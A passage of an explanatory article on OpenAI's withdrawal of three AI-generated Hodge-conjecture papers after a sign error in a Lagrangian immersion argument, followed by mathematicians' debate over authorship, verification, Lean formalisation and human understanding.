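The right-hand column always contains an even crossing, so starting from an immersion with a different J would not have helped.

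An even crossing on an eight-dimensional L could in principle have harmless degrees, such as 4 and 4. But Lekili and Sheridan examined the theorem's proof and found that it always leaves a crossing with a degree of 2. On an eight-dimensional L, the other degree is then 6.

### Where the even crossing comes from

The construction takes a small ball where L looks like a single flat sheet and replaces the sheet with a standard piece that crosses itself once, in degree 2. This piece makes the rest of L flexible, and outside the ball one can cancel crossings of opposite sign in pairs until the remaining ones all have the same sign.

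The crossing inside the ball has to stay. In the example it contributes +1, so the crossings outside must add up to −4, and four of them are odd. If L didn't have to be Lagrangian, one could often cancel the inner crossing against one of these four, leaving three. That isn't possible here, and Lekili and Sheridan call the inner crossing "the cost of flexibility".

Ekholm and colleagues assume that Y is simply connected, meaning that every loop in it can shrink to a point. The mirrors in the withdrawn papers are not simply connected, so the model proved a variation of the theorem in each paper instead of just quoting it. According to Lekili and Sheridan, these variations leave the same degree-2 crossing. The model drew the wrong conclusion from the signs even though its own constructions contained the evidence against it.

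### Why the argument could not be patched

If L has no crossings of degree 2 and meets the other conditions, it is unobstructed, but it can also be unobstructed with such a crossing. OpenAI might have hoped to show that the degree-2 crossing didn't obstruct L, but Lekili and Sheridan argue that such crossings usually do.

They consider discs that stay inside the small ball and have a single corner at the degree-2 crossing, and they outline an argument that the signed count of these discs is plus or minus one. These discs all have the same area a, which shrinks with the ball. Any disc that leaves the larger region around the ball has an area above some fixed minimum, and using the correction b only raises the exponent of T further. For example, if a is 0.01 and every other contribution has an exponent of at least 0.5, nothing can cancel the term T^0.01. The Lagrangian then has the same problem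 as a figure eight with lobes of unequal area.

Making the ball bigger raises a, and eventually other discs might have matching areas. But the ball has to fit around a flat part of L, and an immersion from an h-principle tends to have many wrinkles. Even with a large ball, the other discs would need exactly the right area and the right signs. Lekili and Sheridan see no reason why such discs should exist. They say the immersions are "typically" obstructed, so there may be exceptions, but a proof would have to show why the Lagrangians it needs are among the exceptions.

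The paper on abelian eightfolds used a variant that was meant to remove the crossings by surgery, which cuts out a crossing and joins the loose ends smoothly. This would produce a Lagrangian that does not intersect itself, but with a coarser grading, in which degrees matter only up to multiples of 4. The paper then applied a version of the unobstructedness theorem suited to that grading.

Surgery preserves the coarser grading only if one of the degrees at the crossing leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. The two degrees add up to eight, so an odd crossing has either degrees 1 and 7, where the 1 meets this condition, or degrees 3 and 5, where the 5 does. An even crossing with degrees 2 and 6 doesn't meet it. If all the crossings had been odd, as the paper stated, surgery could have removed them without damaging the grading. But a single even crossing destroys the grading, so the variant depended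 on the same false count as the other two papers.

### The report and the withdrawal

Nathan Humphrey was apparently the first to notice the error, and he reported it to OpenAI. He also described it in an online post and a GitHub repository, which Lekili and Sheridan cite. Both web addresses mention the split eightfold paper, and one includes the term "sign slip" for the problem, so he seems to have found it in the earliest of the three papers, dated 18 September.

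OpenAI withdrew the papers on 7 October, less than 24 hours after publishing them, Retraction Watch reported. Each paper has a notice explaining the gap in its proof, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) ("OpenAI withdraws three mathematics papers over a sign error; Terence Tao reposts a call to stop working with OpenAI"), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

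In the notices, OpenAI withdrew the proofs and left open whether the statements are true. The Hodge conjecture implies all three statements, so disproving any one of them would also disprove the conjecture.

OpenAI archived the original manuscripts instead of deleting them. Lekili and Sheridan link to a fixed snapshot of the repository that contains all three, so readers can still compare the faulty step with their explanation. Readers could not judge from the withdrawal notices alone how much of the rest of the papers might be worth saving.

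The withdrawals reduced the collection from 722 manuscripts to 719, but the number of result families stayed at 372. OpenAI renamed family 032, which Xie lists as "Rational Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties". The new title fits the surviving theorem, so anyone visiting after 7 October would have to open the repository's history file to learn that OpenAI had originally published more.

金融界 reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements, clarify assumptions and dependencies, and fix an outdated citation. With the three withdrawals, that makes 17 manuscripts, a little over 2% of the release. This is not a reliable error rate, because hardly anyone could have read most of the papers closely by then.

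A spokesperson told the press that OpenAI welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, tries to correct errors promptly, and withdraws a paper if it can't repair it. By that standard, OpenAI had decided within a day that it couldn't repair the Hodge papers. Lekili and Sheridan's analysis supports that decision. Correcting the sign puts the proof in the wrong case of the theorem, so the error was more than a slip in the write-up.

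None of the three papers had a Lean proof. Formalising any of them would have required writing the 2013 theorem, or the model's variation on it, in Lean.

### What a careful reader could have noticed

Lekili and Sheridan report that several researchers doubted the papers before OpenAI withdrew them. These researchers objected to the strategy of using an h-principle to produce unobstructed Lagrangians in broad generality, because such Lagrangians are usually rigid. One can often turn a rigid object into a flexible one, but the reverse is rarely possible.

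This was only a reason for suspicion. The theorem of Ekholm and colleagues had overturned what geometers believed about rigidity, so a referee could not have rejected the Hodge papers on instinct. But the instinct was right about which step to doubt. A specialist with one afternoon to spend on the papers would have started with the construction of the Lagrangian, where earlier attempts at the same approach had failed.

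The introduction to the 2013 paper gives a lower bound on the number of crossings for immersions in flat space that satisfy a certain algebraic condition, closely related to being unobstructed. The number must be at least half the total rank of the homology of L, or 128 for the eight-dimensional torus. The flexible construction produces a torus with only two crossings, so that torus fails the condition. The bound doesn't apply directly to the mirrors in the withdrawn papers, but it suggests that immersions with very few crossings are unlikely to be unobstructed.

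A reader could also have found the sign convention from the results in the 2013 paper. In flat space β·β is zero, so the standard count is J = −(−1)ᵏχ(L)/2, and (−1)ᵏJ is negative when χ(L) is positive. If I and J were equal, spaces with positive Euler characteristic would be the ones that need no extra crossings. Ekholm and colleagues state the opposite in a corollary, where the minimum is exactly |χ(L)|/2 when χ(L) is negative, and two more crossings may be necessary otherwise. A later section even gives the formula I = (−1)ᵏχ(L)/2 for this situation, which is −J.

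The sign can also be tested in dimension eight, the dimension of L in the eightfold paper. An exotic sphere, which is topologically a sphere but has a different smooth structure, exists in that dimension. Its Euler characteristic is 2, so J = −1 for an immersion in flat space. If I were equal to J, the theorem would give the exotic sphere an immersion with one crossing. But Ekholm and colleagues point out that in even dimensions only the standard sphere has such an immersion. With the correct sign, the theorem gives an immersion with three crossings, so there is no contradiction.

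These checks are short, but a reader has to suspect the convention before trying them. Lekili and Sheridan don't blame the 2013 paper, whose results are correct and whose convention is consistent throughout. The convention was easy to miss, though, and a human author could have made the same mistake. The theorem's two cases differ only in the sign of I, and the Hodge papers needed one of them, so it would have made sense to try the theorem on a familiar example before relying on it.

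### What may be worth keeping

Lekili and Sheridan consider the mirror approach interesting and worth pursuing. They think that if someone finds a way to construct the necessary unobstructed Lagrangians, the withdrawn papers "may well provide a useful guide" to the other technical parts of the problem, though Lekili and Sheridan have not evaluated those parts.

The missing step has some precedent. In work published in 2025, Jeffrey Hicks constructed new algebraic cycles by showing that Lagrangians in a mirror space were unobstructed. He was not working on the Hodge conjecture, and his Lagrangians are of a different kind from those in the withdrawn papers.

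As a result of the episode, the 2013 theorem's sign convention is also now on record, and geometers have an argument that the immersions the theorem produces are typically obstructed. Because of this obstruction, anyone who returns to the mirror approach to the three Hodge statements will probably need a way to construct Lagrangians without creating the degree-2 crossing.

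## What mathematicians outside and inside OpenAI said afterwards

In the first week, mathematicians seem to have talked less about the Hodge papers than about the theorem on the zeros of the zeta function. Siobhan Roberts interviewed several of them for the New York Times article that The Straits Times reprinted. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told her that one of the proofs, apparently that of the zeta theorem, would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". More than three dozen mathematicians spoke to The Verge, and their words for the release included "overwhelming" and "surreal", according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary on an AI news site.

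Few people could have judged the CM paper in a week, and OpenAI withdrew the other three Hodge papers after a day. But several critics objected to how OpenAI carried out the release, and their objections apply to the Hodge papers too.

### Authors, journals and failure rates

Two days after the release, Proofs and Prompts, a website for mathematicians, began collecting short reactions, signed by name only, in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). One contributor, Roman Sauer, recognised his own work in the solutions. His favourite technique replaces a manifold with an object from ergodic theory. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert later extended their work. The technique and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which Sauer thinks could hardly be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

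Henry Wilton was angry about the same kind of borrowing, calling it a "basic financial injustice" that OpenAI's valuable models had learned to reason from work that mathematicians had given away for free. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training data, so outsiders can't measure how much the models drew on this work. Some of the borrowing is visible in the CM proof, which builds on reductions by André and Hazama and on the theta series of Kudla and Millson.

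Wilton also argued that OpenAI's refusal to name authors implies that mathematics is no longer a human activity. OpenAI's defence, given in August, was that naming staff would misrepresent what people had done. Both arguments depend on the model having done the work alone. OpenAI's defence is harder to apply to the CM paper, which was an exception to the standard procedure. If a mathematician supplied an idea, leaving out that person's name is also misleading.

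Wilton's complaint that OpenAI doesn't submit its results to journals is harder to defend. AGMAI, the advisory group, had recommended journal submission only for papers that a named mathematician understands and takes responsibility for, and OpenAI named nobody. Journals would also have struggled with 722 submissions at once. But Wilton has a point that readers lose something, because an editor who accepts a paper for review has to find someone to read it, and nobody has to read the CM paper on GitHub. He expected to need months for the thirteen or more problems he cares about, and a quick look suggested to him that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality".

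Wilton was only partly right that OpenAI had withheld its failure rates and its method of choosing problems. The company had not disclosed how it chose the problems, but it had disclosed that the model attempted about 4,000 of them, as TechSpot reported.

### The Association for Human Mathematics

AHM rejected the release as a whole in a short statement from its communications working group on 7 October. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," the group wrote. It accused OpenAI of ignoring its own advisers and of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". It said that publishing more than 700 files at once was "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

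Terence Tao reposted the statement on his blog as a guest post, so it shouldn't be read as his own opinion. Later in October he hosted the announcement of the project to revise OpenAI's papers. A mathematician could support both the statement and the project, because revising a published manuscript doesn't require working with the company. But the revisers evidently think the manuscripts are worth revising, while AHM urged scepticism about their value.

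Aaronson noted that many people on social media had mocked the sentence about nobody asking. He imagined G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those bizarre identities. He added that AHM's members don't speak for mathematicians in general.

The joke works against the literal sentence, since hardly anyone asks for research in pure mathematics, but less well against a complaint about who has to do the checking. Geometers stuck on a step in the CM paper have nobody to question, whereas Hardy could bring Ramanujan to Cambridge and ask him for years where his formulas came from.

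AHM exaggerates when it writes that OpenAI "claimed to derive its legitimacy" from AGMAI. OpenAI claimed only to have drawn on the group's advice.

OpenAI refused AGMAI's request to stop testing internal models, but its argument that it needs such tests has some independent support. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) describes the history of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems whose writers already know the answers. Yang-Hui He helped write the hardest of the original four tiers, and OpenAI funded the benchmark. In April 2025 the best models scored close to zero on that tier. By the summer of 2026 one model had reached 90%, and OpenAI's newest were slightly higher. Once models score over 90% on a test, it can't do much to show whether the next one is better, so a company has a real reason to try open problems.

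That reason explains why OpenAI ran the tests, but not why it had to test the model before releasing it to mathematicians, the order AGMAI objected to, or why it published so many results on one day. Publishing them together is easier to defend, because AGMAI had also asked companies to release significant results as soon as possible. If OpenAI had spread the manuscripts over a year, critics could have accused it of withholding them.

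AHM also rejected what it described as OpenAI's assertion that the release "advances our subject". Whether it does depends on what counts as an advance. The CM theorem is a useful case to consider because it has already affected someone's research.

### A researcher who can use the CM theorem

On 28 November the Financial Times reported on Dongryul Kim, a researcher in London. According to Век, which summarised the article in Russian, the CM theorem bears directly on his research and let him remove some technical complications. Vesti, a Russian broadcaster that also covered the article, describes him as a number theorist. Kim was glad, from a purely mathematical point of view, that the problem was solved. But he did not know whether anyone yet understood the proof, and he thought this put everyone in a very strange position.

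Kim's experience counts against AHM's view if making other people's research easier is an advance. But if he replaces a long argument of his own with a citation of the CM theorem, his result becomes only as reliable as a manuscript that he doesn't think anyone has understood. He could keep the longer argument in an appendix, but then he would lose much of the benefit. His doubt about the proof is reasonable, since no mathematician seems to have publicly claimed to follow all of it.

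Kim's remark combines two problems, and a computer can help more with the one of checking whether the theorem is true. A Lean proof would establish that, provided the theorem was stated correctly in the code. According to Quanta Magazine's dispatch of 11 November, formalisation had become much faster. In September Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in about 13 million lines of code. By 9 November the company said it could do the same in 30 hours. Axiom Math, a start-up, had meanwhile formalised the Weil conjectures and the Stacks Project, a huge open-source textbook of algebraic geometry.

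The textbook would provide some of the foundations for a Lean version of the CM proof, but somebody would probably still have to write the ball quotients and the p-adic Hodge theory. After Fermat's Last Theorem, the CM paper seems within reach, and the lack of a Lean proof may now be mostly a matter of priorities.

Formalisation also gives some idea of how often human mathematicians publish mistakes. Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages. Those errors were minor and correctable, unlike the sign error in the withdrawn Hodge papers.

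A Lean proof would help less with Kim's other problem. He would know he could safely cite the theorem, but he might have no better idea of why it is true or whether the method extends to his own questions. Mathematicians are already in this position with the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced an AI proof of it on 20 November and presented the proof in Lean. Век reports that some members of the Lean community are fully confident the proof is correct, but people are still arguing about whether anyone understands it.

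### OpenAI's mathematicians in November

No OpenAI mathematician is known to have commented in November on the Hodge papers or on the October release as a whole, though staff may have discussed them in talks or on podcasts. The company's known response to the sign error consists of the withdrawal notices and a spokesperson's general remarks about correcting mistakes.

OpenAI has hired at least one mathematician who would be well placed to comment. Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in Philadelphia in late July and announced a few hours later that he was joining the company, according to Coda Story. One mathematics professor, speaking off the record, called this "a dick move". Tsimerman is best known for his work on the André–Oort conjecture, which he proved for the spaces that parametrise abelian varieties. In that case, the conjecture is about how abelian varieties with CM are distributed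 among all the others. It is partly named after Yves André, whose reduction to Weil classes is part of the background to OpenAI's proof.

No public evidence shows that Tsimerman worked on or read the CM paper, and he may not have started at OpenAI by September. But his appointment makes it more plausible that someone at the company could have checked the paper properly. If he or another specialist did, OpenAI could ease much of Kim's worry by publishing a signed note on what that person verified.

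### What mathematics is for

OpenAI could resolve some of these disagreements by publishing more. Releasing the prompt for the CM paper and a list of the failed attempts on the Hodge conjecture would address much of Wilton's complaint about missing information. AHM would probably still object, because it wants "a vision of science that centers human understanding", which better records would not provide.

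OpenAI described its aim differently at a company forum in March 2026, where a speaker said that the company took no pride in solving olympiad problems and that "the real ambition is to push the frontier of science". By that standard, the CM theorem is a success if it is correct and others can use it, as Kim has begun to do.

He is more cynical about the companies, which he thinks pursue mathematics because they want to sell a product whose answers customers can verify, and mathematics is the clearest test of whether a machine is right. A company can have both motives. But the Hodge papers would be a poor advertisement for verifiability, since three of the four were wrong and none had a Lean proof when OpenAI released them.

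Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, accepted that mathematicians had learned many new facts from the release, but insisted that "the end goal must always be human understanding". He added that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are good. Yang-Hui He's essay supports this division of labour. He and his colleagues proposed a test for AI-made conjectures. To pass, a conjecture must arise without human steering, be concrete enough to state, and be hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. In his view, no major conjecture has passed. Humans also posed the CM case of the Hodge conjecture, and Milne had worked out years earlier why the answer would matter.

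Henry Bradford worried about where people with that kind of judgment will come from. It takes years of effort to become good enough to contribute to mathematics, and he feared that bright young people may no longer have a reason to make that effort. This is a serious problem for OpenAI's aim as well as AHM's, because if nobody trains in algebraic geometry, nobody like Kim will be around to use the CM theorem, unless models take over that work too.

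Aaronson's view falls between the two sides. He wants mathematicians to hold AI companies to account, and he wants to keep human understanding at the centre. But he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do new things with them, some of practical value. He agrees with AHM about the goal but not about whether the release can serve it.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must, by definition, be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. Human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes and rely on unwritten background knowledge, so formal completeness can't be what makes them valuable. By this definition, the CM manuscript isn't yet a proof, even if every line is correct.

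Oddly, under this definition an unchanged manuscript would become a proof on the day a geometer finally understood it. It's simpler to say that a correct argument proves the theorem and that mathematicians want more than proofs. The triumph also wouldn't be empty for Kim, who gets a usable theorem either way.

But De Toffoli and Duede are right that understanding is more than an optional addition to a finished proof. The researchers who distrusted the three Hodge papers before OpenAI withdrew them understood the geometry well enough to suspect the faulty step without checking every sign.
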